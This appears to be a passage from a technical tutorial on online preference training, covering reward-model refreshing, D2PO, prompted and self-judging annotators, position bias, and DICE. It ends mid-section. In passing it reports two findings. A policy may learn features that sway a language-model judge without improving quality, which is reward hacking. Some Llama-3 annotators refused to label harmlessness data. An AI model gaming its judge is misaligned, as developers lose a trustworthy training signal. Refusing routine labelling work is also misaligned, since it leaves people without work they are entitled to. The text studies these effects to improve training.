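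The obvious remedy for a stale reward model is to keep training it. Asghari and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In the first, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 labels, using all the data so far. In the second, they made small updates to both after every 64 labels. Retraining more often gives better results, but starting over each time soon takes too much computing, so small updates are more practical.

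A refreshed reward model can also score pairs that the original annotator never saw, so the policy can train on more pairs than the annotator labels. In the online system of Asghari and colleagues, the policy trained on about four pairs for every label collected.

D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO) applies the same idea to DPO. It uses a trusted annotator, such as a person or GPT-4, for a small number of labels and a separate evaluator, normally a reward model, for the rest:

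1. The current policy writes pairs of responses. The evaluator labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the result.
2. At intervals, the developer selects a few recent pairs, either at random or by taking those to which the evaluator gives the closest scores.
3. The trusted annotator labels the selected pairs.
4. These labels update both the evaluator and the policy, and the loop starts again.

The evaluator learns only from the trusted labels, so its own mistakes don't become its training data. In the artificial tasks, the trusted annotator supplied 1,000 to 4,000 labels during a run, and the evaluator supplied 16,000 to 64,000.

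Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with online DPO that used only the trusted labels. D2PO reached a higher score on two of the four artificial tasks and reached the top score sooner on a third, but had no clear advantage on the arithmetic task. In their main example, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a score of about 35, while online DPO needed 300. They attribute this example to the word-list task, but the highest possible score there is 30, so it probably comes from a task that rewards using many different nouns. Both methods had also used 1,600 labels before the run began, so the totals were 1,700 and 1,900, a much smaller proportional difference.

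The evidence that refreshing keeps the evaluator accurate is stronger. Singhal and colleagues tested the original reward model and the refreshed evaluator on the same new pairs, and the refreshed one was usually more accurate. Using the same pairs matters because accuracy could also fall if the pairs get harder as the policy improves.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a Llama 2 7B policy on UltraFeedback prompts with 500 new labels from GPT-4. D2PO raised the scores GPT-4 gave the policy more than the other methods did, but it brought no consistent gain on AlpacaEval 2. The method makes most sense when trusted labels are slow to get, as human labels are. A developer whose prompted annotator can label responses as fast as the policy generates them has less need for a second evaluator.

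### OAIF's tests of prompted annotators

A prompted language model needs no preference data, and the developer can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. Its quality depends on the model behind it. Guo and colleagues trained the same PaLM 2-XS policy on summaries with three sizes of annotator and had Gemini Pro compare the results with four other models:

| Opponent | Extra-small annotator | Small annotator | Large annotator |
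|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 82.3% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| Offline DPO | 35.8% | 46.7% | 82.1% |
| RLAIF | 41.3% | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| RLHF | 50.4% | 63.9% | 87.5% |

Even an annotator no larger than the policy produced an improvement over the SFT model. But only the large annotator made online DPO better than offline DPO, which learned from human labels. Human raters judged the policy trained with the extra-small annotator less harshly than Gemini Pro did, giving it an average of 3.41 out of 5, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

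An annotator can also be weaker than the policy it trains. With PaLM 2-S as the policy and the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the annotator, online DPO beat the SFT model on 77% of helpfulness prompts and beat offline DPO on 59%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weaker annotator can work because choosing between two responses is easier than writing a good one. With the large annotator, the win rates were much higher, at 92% and 89%.

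One experiment tested how far the prompt controls the trained model's behaviour by asking the annotator to favour "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" responses. The average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40 respectively. Human raters' quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, though even the shortest responses scored slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. With a reward model, the same change would have required new labels and retraining.

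### Position bias

OAIF shows its annotator each pair of responses in both orders because of position bias. He and colleagues measured this bias by showing language models the same human-labelled pairs in both orders. On average, the models chose the human-preferred response 63.0% of the time when it came first and 69.3% when it came second.

Individual models can be much worse than this average suggests. When judging pairs of summaries, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with people 27.5% of the time in one order and 93.8% when the summaries were swapped. It must have picked the second summary about five times out of six. Qwen2-7B tended to pick the first.

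In online training, position bias mostly acts as noise. The policy writes both responses, so if their order is random, it can't learn to exploit the annotator's preference for one position. But the noise can be severe. With only one query per pair, the Llama model's labels would match human choices about 61% of the time, not far above chance.

Repeating a query with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges and found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent between runs but had the strongest position bias. Its choices split about 69 to 31 between the two positions, where an unbiased judge's would be near 50 to 50.

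Querying the annotator with the responses in both orders reveals position bias. OAIF's averaging over the two orders needs token probabilities, which most of the providers that Norman and colleagues used don't return. A developer who gets only a written verdict can drop the pair when the two verdicts conflict, or give both labels equal weight.

### Asking for a preference or a score

Scoring each response separately avoids position bias, because the annotator never sees the two side by side. He and colleagues asked ten language models for a score from 1 to 10 for each response and, in a separate test, for a preference between the two. They compared both with human choices on about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table shows the agreement for five of the annotators, with the figure for scores first and the figure for preferences second:

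| Annotator | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.0% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 71.2% | 73.9% / 67.2% |
| Mistral-8x7B | 75.9% / 67.8% | 72.4% / 68.6% | 72.1% / 51.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.3% / 65.7% | 72.1% / 66.4% | 61.9% / 61.4% |

Scores agreed with people more often in all 28 comparisons, though a few of the differences were too small to mean much. The two Llama-3 models have no harmlessness results because their safety training led to too many invalid answers. A developer who wants labels on sensitive conversations should first check whether the annotator refuses to give them.

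The comparison puts preferences at an unnecessary disadvantage. He et al. calculated the agreement rate for each order of the responses separately and averaged the two. OAIF instead combines the annotator's two answers into one label, which cancels much of the position bias. Scores clearly do better than a single preference query but might not do better than OAIF's pair of queries.

A forced choice also hides how close two responses are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two responses' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. The same judges still picked winners when asked for a preference, and often picked a different one when asked again. DPO treats such a label like any other. Scores show that the pair is nearly tied, so the developer can drop it or use a soft label. But coarse scores produce many ties, and dropping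 them all wastes the responses.

Pairwise preferences also seem easier to manipulate than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features that appeal to a language-model judge without improving the response. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. An online policy might learn to produce such features by itself, since training reinforces the responses the judge prefers.

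It is less clear that scores lead to a better policy. He et al. report that methods trained on scores needed only a fifth to a third as many annotations as online DPO, IPO and SLiC trained on preferences. The training algorithms also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. At the end of training, RLOO with scores was within two points of online DPO with preferences on all three tasks, while DAR, He et al.'s own score-based method, did better than both.

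### How accurate annotators were in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2026, when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the newest models. MT-Bench records which of two responses human experts preferred, while JudgeBench asks which response is objectively correct. RewardBench is an older and easier set of chosen and rejected responses. Position bias is the distance from an even split, in percentage points:

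| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 86.4% | 93.7% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% | 19.2 |

Newer models were far better than older ones at recognising correct answers, but hardly any better at predicting what people like. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. A cheap judge with little position bias may therefore be almost as good as the most capable one for conversation and style, but the choice of judge matters much more for mathematics or code. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so a judge that reasons first might do better.

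Agreement figures need care, because two judges can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, the best kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement can't be the main reason for the gap between this and the 85%, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), correcting for chance would turn 85% into a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the judges seem to handle poorly.

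Human labels can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree about summaries of code or descriptions of code changes, pooling their votes into one label often makes language-model judges seem to match or surpass people.

Online training also produces pairs that are harder to judge than those in most benchmarks, because the same policy writes both responses. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of models that act as caregivers, a language-model judge matched the human majority on 81% of 400 pairs. Its kappa was 0.78 when one model was clearly better than the other, but 0.43 when the two were close. An annotator is therefore probably less accurate during an online run than its published accuracy suggests, and developers should test it on pairs from the policy they are training.

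Small reward models can compete with much larger prompted judges. In most of RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% on the benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Gemini did better than Skywork-Reward-V2 at mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. Both prompted models date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher than the reward model.

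### Would it be simpler to imitate the annotator?

A language model that can judge responses can also write them, so the policy could learn to imitate its responses. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues argue that gains from AI feedback often arise because the policy was not first trained this way. Many public SFT datasets contained responses from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4, so the feedback may only have made up for weak demonstrations.

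One study compared two-stage training with plain SFT on a range of open base models, using a fixed set of prompts. The two-stage models were trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest. The other models were trained only with SFT, on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. SFT alone matched or beat two-stage training for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the two-stage models, DPO added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The model that supplied the labels also judged the finished policies, which should have favoured DPO.

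The pairs in this experiment were fixed in advance, so it did not test online training. Each pair contained one response from the model that wrote the demonstrations and one from the SFT model. Sharma and colleagues attribute the result partly to a lack of good responses to learn from, and illustrate this with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses are mostly around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's samples improves the student, but those samples include too few excellent responses for it to catch up with the teacher. Online training can reduce this problem, because an improved policy generates better responses for the next batch. Sharma and colleagues expect AI feedback to be promising when the data cover a wide enough range of responses and the labels are accurate.

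OAIF's results address only part of the objection. Feedback from PaLM 2-XS improved a policy of the same size and a larger one, so feedback can help even when the annotator is no stronger than the policy. But the main results used feedback from PaLM 2-L, and Guo and colleagues did not compare them with SFT on PaLM 2-L's own responses.

The objection is weaker when the annotator is an ordinary reward model, which can't write demonstrations, or when the developer's policy is already as good as any available model, so there is nothing better to imitate. Sharma and colleagues also don't extend their argument to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare responses than to write excellent ones. When the annotator is a much stronger language model, a developer should first fine-tune the policy on that model's responses to the training prompts, then add online training only if it improves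 on the fine-tuned policy.

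## Letting the model label its own responses

When no stronger model is available, the policy itself becomes a candidate for annotator. Self-labelling avoids the price of outside judgements and needs no separate reward model. The policy can supply a training signal in several ways:

| Signal | What the developer computes | What the policy needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted score | A written mark out of 5 for each response | The ability to follow a marking scheme |
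| Verdict on a pair | Which of the tokens "A" and "B" is more likely | Usually some training on preference pairs |
| Graded preference | The probability of "A" relative to "B" | The same |
| Implicit reward | $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ | An earlier round of DPO |
| Log-probability | $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | Nothing |
| Inverse entropy | One divided by the average uncertainty per token | Nothing |

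### Asking the model for a judgement

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) have the model mark each response out of five. Under their prompt, a response earns one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, clear organisation and expert knowledge. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the score. Because scores vary between attempts, the method averages three.

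The wording of the prompt strongly affects the model's judgements. Before any training on judging, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described levels of quality. The second figure is probably so far below 50% because many scores were tied.

Written justifications are slow to generate, so this method suits large batches better than step-by-step training. SELF-JUDGE, from *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), needs only one token per verdict. It turns each preference pair into two training examples. One teaches the model to write the chosen response, and the other shows it both responses and teaches it to pick the letter of the better one. The method then makes two copies of the trained model. One is the policy, and the other stays frozen and serves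 as both DPO's reference model and the judge, which reads each pair in both orders. Memory therefore holds two models, as in ordinary DPO.

With Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness data, SELF-JUDGE won 44.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the older and easier version of AlpacaEval 2, while offline DPO won 35.1% and RLHF 33.5%. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over offline DPO almost disappeared, at 80.8% against 80.3%. When the changing policy replaced the frozen copy as judge, the win rate on the helpfulness data fell slightly, from 44.9% to 42.4%, so a self-judge doesn't have to improve along with the policy to be useful.

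The probabilities of the two letters also give a graded preference. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rescale them to sum to one and use the result as a soft label, much as DP3O does with a reward model's probabilities. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6, the updates stop when the margin $\beta h$ reaches $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. In their tests with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, soft labels worked better than hard labels with either DPO or IPO.

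Lee and colleagues argue that a language model's token probabilities don't measure confidence unless someone has calibrated them. When they used these probabilities as the reward in RLHF, the win rate was 28.5%, compared with 33.5% for an ordinary reward model. This is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' result, because they use the probability as a target rather than a reward. Bad calibration then sets the wrong margin, whereas reinforcement learning on a badly calibrated reward keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores highest.

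A small model may be unable to judge responses without training. TinyLlama agreed with human labels on 45% of helpfulness pairs and 52% of summary pairs, no better than guessing. Training on 2% of the preference data raised agreement to 57% and 62%, and training on all of it raised agreement to about 70%. Oddly, the policies trained with the 2% judge scored almost as well as those trained with the full one. Those scores came from other reward models, and Zhai and colleagues also saw responses getting longer, so I wouldn't conclude that a judge with 57% accuracy is good enough.

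### Reading a preference from probabilities

A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward that can be used to score responses. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this reward to label new responses. Their method, DICE, computes it from the probability of each response under the trained model and under its reference model, so it needs no judging prompt.

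Implicit rewards tend to favour long responses. In the first batch that Chen and colleagues labelled, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. They therefore subtract a penalty for each character:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

A search picks the value of $\alpha$ that makes chosen and rejected responses about equally long on average. For Zephyr-7B this was 0.023. Here is how the calculation works for an invented pair, with $\beta = 0.1$:

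| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −180 | −170 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −240 | −215 |
| Difference | +60 | +45 |
| Implicit reward | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Length in characters | 900 | 800 |
| Length penalty | 20.7 | 18.4 |
| Reward after the penalty | −14.7 | −13.9 |

A's implicit reward is 1.5 higher than B's, which corresponds to an 82% chance of winning. But A is 100 characters longer, which lowers its score by 2.3 points, so B becomes the chosen response.

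The policy's raw log-probability is also higher for B, by 10. It measures how likely a response is now, whatever the cause, whereas the implicit reward measures how much preference training has already raised the response's probability. The raw log-probability also tends to be higher for short responses, because every extra token makes the total more negative.

Entropy is a related measure that doesn't add up over the length of the response. At each position, it is low if the policy puts most of its probability on one next token and high if it spreads it over many:

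$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Averaging $H_t$ over the response and taking the inverse gives a high score to text that the policy generated with low uncertainty.

### The early results

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and 3,200 answers written by people. They also gave the model 1,630 examples of judging. To build these, they had an earlier version of the model score responses and kept the scores that agreed with human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. DPO used 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

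| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Length of responses | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | not given | not given | 65.1% |
| SFT on answers and judging | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-labelling | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The length column shows length relative to the second row, which is set to 1. The win rates are not corrected for length, so part of the rise may come from longer responses. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and saw the same trend.

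The model became a better judge as it became a better writer, which was the most exciting result in early 2024 because it suggested that the model could keep improving itself. But most of the improvement in judging, 13.6 of the 16.6 points, came from examples filtered by human rankings, before self-labelling began. The two rounds of self-labelling added the other 3 points. Mathematics and reasoning improved less than other categories, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

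DICE starts later in the process, from models that have already had DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the best and worst by the length-corrected reward become a pair. The new pairs then go into a mixture with some of the original preference data. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
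| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Two more rounds of offline DPO | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Two rounds with prompted self-scores | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| One round of DICE | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

DICE gained 8.0 and 9.4 points in two rounds, but Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. They suggest that scores obtained by prompting the model did worse because whole-number scores from 0 to 5 can't separate responses that are all fairly good.

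The DICE paper also reports that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, while a reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%. But Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that a reward model gives better labels than the policy's implicit rewards. I give the DICE comparison less weight because its pairs came from the dataset built using the implicit reward. The implicit reward had scored the two responses in each pair very differently, while the reward model may have given similar scores to the responses in many pairs.

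### Where new information could come from

With no outside judge, the next training set depends only on the policy, the prompts, the scoring rule and chance. Self-labelling can therefore make better use of what the policy already contains, but it can't add facts the policy never learned or reveal where people's preferences differ from what the policy has learned about them.

A model's labels for its own responses draw on earlier human labels, extending their effect to new responses. They also draw on knowledge from pretraining that affects the model's judgements more than its writing. Using this knowledge depends on judging being easier than writing.

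There are good reasons to expect a model to find judging responses easier than writing them. A policy writes one token at a time and usually can't take back a weak opening, while a judge sees both complete responses. The policy's responses also vary in quality, so to improve, it only has to recognise its better ones, and training can then make them more common.

In SELF-JUDGE, Lee and colleagues had a trained policy write 16 responses to each prompt and pick one by judging them itself in a knockout tournament. This raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 80.0% to 88.4% without further training, which is fairly direct evidence that the policy could tell which of its responses would do better with the benchmark's judge, GPT-4. But the policy had learned to judge from GPT-4's ratings, so the result may overstate how well it would predict human preferences.

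The argument is weakest where judging requires the same skill as writing. A policy that gets a calculation wrong because it has learned the method incorrectly will probably mark the same mistake as correct when it judges. Sampling more responses doesn't help with errors that affect both writing and judging.

For the implicit reward, one can work out what self-labelling adds under ideal conditions. Suppose the policy trains on its own implicit reward and keeps the old reference model and the same $\beta$. The best policy is then

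$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \pi$$

which is the policy it already has. DICE instead makes the current policy the new reference model, and the best policy becomes proportional to $\pi \cdot (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This repeats the previous change. If the first round of DPO tripled the odds of one response over another, the next triples them again. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because DICE uses hard labels and the policy generalises imperfectly, but the formula contains no new evidence about what people want.

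An experiment with one round on Zephyr fits this account. The figures are again length-corrected win rates, from a starting point of 12.7%:

| | No length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled pairs only | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Half self-labelled, half original pairs | 15.9% | 19.0% |

The implicit reward alone produced almost no gain. Most of the gain came when the developers added a length penalty so that chosen responses wouldn't be longer on average than rejected ones. Doubling the penalty reduced the win rate to 14–15%, so the reward did contain useful information about quality once the length bias was gone.

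Replaying the original pairs is meant to limit drift. An imperfect implicit reward can reinforce its own mistakes from round to round, and the original pairs pull the policy back towards labels that the model did not produce. In this single round, replay made little difference once the length penalty was in place. Over two rounds, an equal mixture of original and self-labelled pairs worked best for Zephyr.

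The other experiments also relied on some outside help. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to choose when to stop each round of training, and a separate chat model to write the new prompts. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ using scores on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which they report their results. This help doesn't invalidate the gains, but a developer with no outside judge should expect smaller ones.

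### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, try to explain mathematically why the loop improves a model when it could just as well degrade it. Their reward is the policy's own log-probability, which is easier to analyse than the prompted score used by Yuan and colleagues.

In each round the policy writes $n$ pairs of responses. The loss then fits the difference between their implicit rewards to the difference between their log-probabilities, with the current policy as the reference model. If the fit is perfect, the next policy is

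$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them makes large ones larger and small ones smaller. Suppose the policy gives three possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the most likely answer rises to 66%, then 87%, then 98%, while the second falls from 30% to under 2%.

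This helps if the favourite is usually right. Suppose it is right on 70% of prompts like this one, and the second answer is right on the rest. The policy's accuracy rises from 44% to 69% in three rounds, because it stops giving answers to which it assigns lower probability. But accuracy can never exceed 70%, and on the other 30% of prompts the policy almost stops giving the right answer. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. This sharpening could explain such results even if the policy learned nothing new.

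Their theorem concerns the policy's favourite response after $T$ rounds, $y_T^*$, and the share of prompts on which its probability is still no higher than $1-\delta$:

$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{1-T}}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting policy is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the favourite response. It can be very large for text. If the favourite has 100 tokens and each token has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000.

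The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The set of policies that the model can represent includes the ideal one.
- The favourite response has a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt in every round.
- The favourite always leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.
- The KL penalty is weak, with $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail on a share of prompts proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring constants and the size of the model class. In the theorem, the term $I_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. They conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor initial model.

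I don't think the theorem supports this conclusion as they state it. They define $c$ as the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the starting policy, so $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$. The other term, $S$, is therefore always at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, and more rounds can at most halve the total. Leaving the starting policy out of $c$ would avoid the problem, but the theorem would then assume that all later policies are reasonably confident, which is much of what it is meant to prove.

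Even a repaired version of the guarantee would not ensure correct answers. The favourite response is the one with the highest probability under the policy, so the guarantee also holds when the policy comes to assign high probability to a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit any external preference and describe them as building internal consistency.

### When the two responses become too similar

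The loop can stall when it runs out of bad examples. As the policy improves, its worst response to a prompt gets closer in quality to its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* by running four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B and having GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

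The direction of a DPO update is the difference between two gradients, one for each response. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on this difference:

$$\big\| \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \big\| \le C\, \|h^+ - h^-\|$$

The vectors $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the model's internal representations of the two responses, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the pair. If the representations become nearly identical, the two directions cancel and the update vanishes. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that texts correspond one-to-one with points in a continuous space, but even without that assumption, the policy can learn little from two nearly identical responses.

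The paper describes this as a collapse of training, which seems too strong for its own results. The length-corrected win rate of ordinary self-rewarding kept rising over the four rounds, though unevenly, from 13.3% to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%.

Their remedy takes the rejected responses from the past and the chosen ones from a preview of the future:

1. The current policy and the original SFT model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current policy scores them all.
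2. The current policy's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it takes its place.
4. DPO trains the current policy on the revised pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

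Each round of their method takes two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method had a length-corrected win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the improvement came from the old rejected responses, which gave 25.7% on their own. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 12.5 points. It was 3.1 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 3 billion.

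When the original model supplies the rejected responses, the policy learns to move away from everything typical of that model, including features unrelated to quality. Responses on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,324 characters for the original model, 1,882 after ordinary self-rewarding and 2,063 after the new method. The correction for length should remove most of this effect from the win rates, but a developer would still need to watch for longer responses.

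### When the self-judge is wrong

A larger gap between chosen and rejected responses does not help if the policy ranks them badly. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this in *Learning from Saturated Data*, using problems that a model always solves. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answer GSM8K training problems eight times each and kept the 2,302 problems it got right every time. Because every answer was correct, any signal had to come from differences in reasoning quality.

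They ranked the eight solutions in four ways: by the model's own pairwise verdicts, by those of the much larger Qwen3-30B, by inverse entropy and at random. They then trained offline on the rankings, using either DPO on the best and worst solutions or a ranking loss that fits the order of all eight. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test, where the starting model scored 67.8%:

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Ranking loss | Correlation with the strong judge |
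|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 75.5% | 70.3% | – |
| Inverse entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% | 0.56 |
| Self-judge | 69.3% | 55.4% | −0.2 |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% | not given |

On average, the self-judge slightly preferred the solutions that the strong judge considered worse. With the ranking loss, training on its labels was far more harmful than training on random labels. DPO was less sensitive to these labels, perhaps because it uses only two of the eight solutions and has a reference model that limits how far the policy moves. Its gain of 1.5 points with the self-judge is small enough to be noise.

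The result shows that a policy can solve a problem every time and still be unable to tell which of its solutions is better. Position bias may have contributed to the failure, since the judge saw each pair in only one order. The judge was also a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is unusually weak, so the result doesn't show that a large current model would fail in the same way.

Inverse entropy did surprisingly well for a signal that requires no judge. On another of the study's tasks, long sums of additions and subtractions, it beat the strong judge. But it worked only for the base model. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, DPO with inverse entropy lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3% to 82.1%, probably because instruction tuning had already made the model confident and further sharpening was excessive.

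Other proposed fixes try to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. It also describes an earlier method, meta-rewarding, in which the model evaluates its own judgements. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains for agreement between the different rewards that one model can produce. Its judging prompt contains instructions not to be influenced by order or length. Training for agreement can filter out random errors, but it can't correct a bias that all the internal rewards share.

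Using a better outside judge may be a simpler fix. Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-judging, while the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, both for ordinary self-rewarding and for their own method.

### When to use it

Self-labelling is reasonable for conversation and style when the policy has already learned from real preference data and no better annotator is available or affordable. If the policy has been through DPO and the developer still has the reference model and the original pairs, DICE is probably the first method to try, because its labelling requires no prompt and no extra training. Its length penalty is essential. If the policy hasn't had DPO but can follow a judging prompt, a frozen copy can compare each pair of responses in both orders, with a single-token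 verdict for each order, and the two results can be averaged. This takes less compute than generating written scores.

A model that judges its own responses needs the same accuracy check as any other annotator. If it agrees with trusted labels only slightly more often than chance, those labels are better used to train it to judge. For mathematics and code, a program that checks answers is a much safer source of labels. Published gains mostly come from the first two or three rounds, so a longer run needs new labels from outside the model.

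## Turning annotations into updates

The loss determines how the annotator's labels change each response's probability, and different losses can produce quite different changes from the same labels. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the annotator scores them 8, 6, 5 and 1 out of 10. The table gives each method's multiplier on the gradient of each response's log-probability at the first update, while the policy still equals the reference model. A positive multiplier raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. Only the signs and relative sizes within a row matter, because the learning rate rescales the whole row.

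| Method | Scored 8 | Scored 6 | Scored 5 | Scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best of four | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Score minus the group mean | +3 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| GRPO | +1.18 | +0.39 | 0 | −1.57 |
| DAR, with penalties that sum to 1 | +3.2 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |

### Pairing the best with the worst

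Iterative DPO usually pairs the best response with the worst, so here it would train on the 8 and the 1. The 6 and the 5 have no effect. Neither does the size of the gap between the paired scores, so a pair scored 8 and 7 would produce the same first update. Training on all six pairs includes the middle responses, but how hard it pushes each response up or down depends only on how many comparisons that response wins. It therefore pushes the 5 down as strongly as it pushes the 6 up, although their scores are one point apart.

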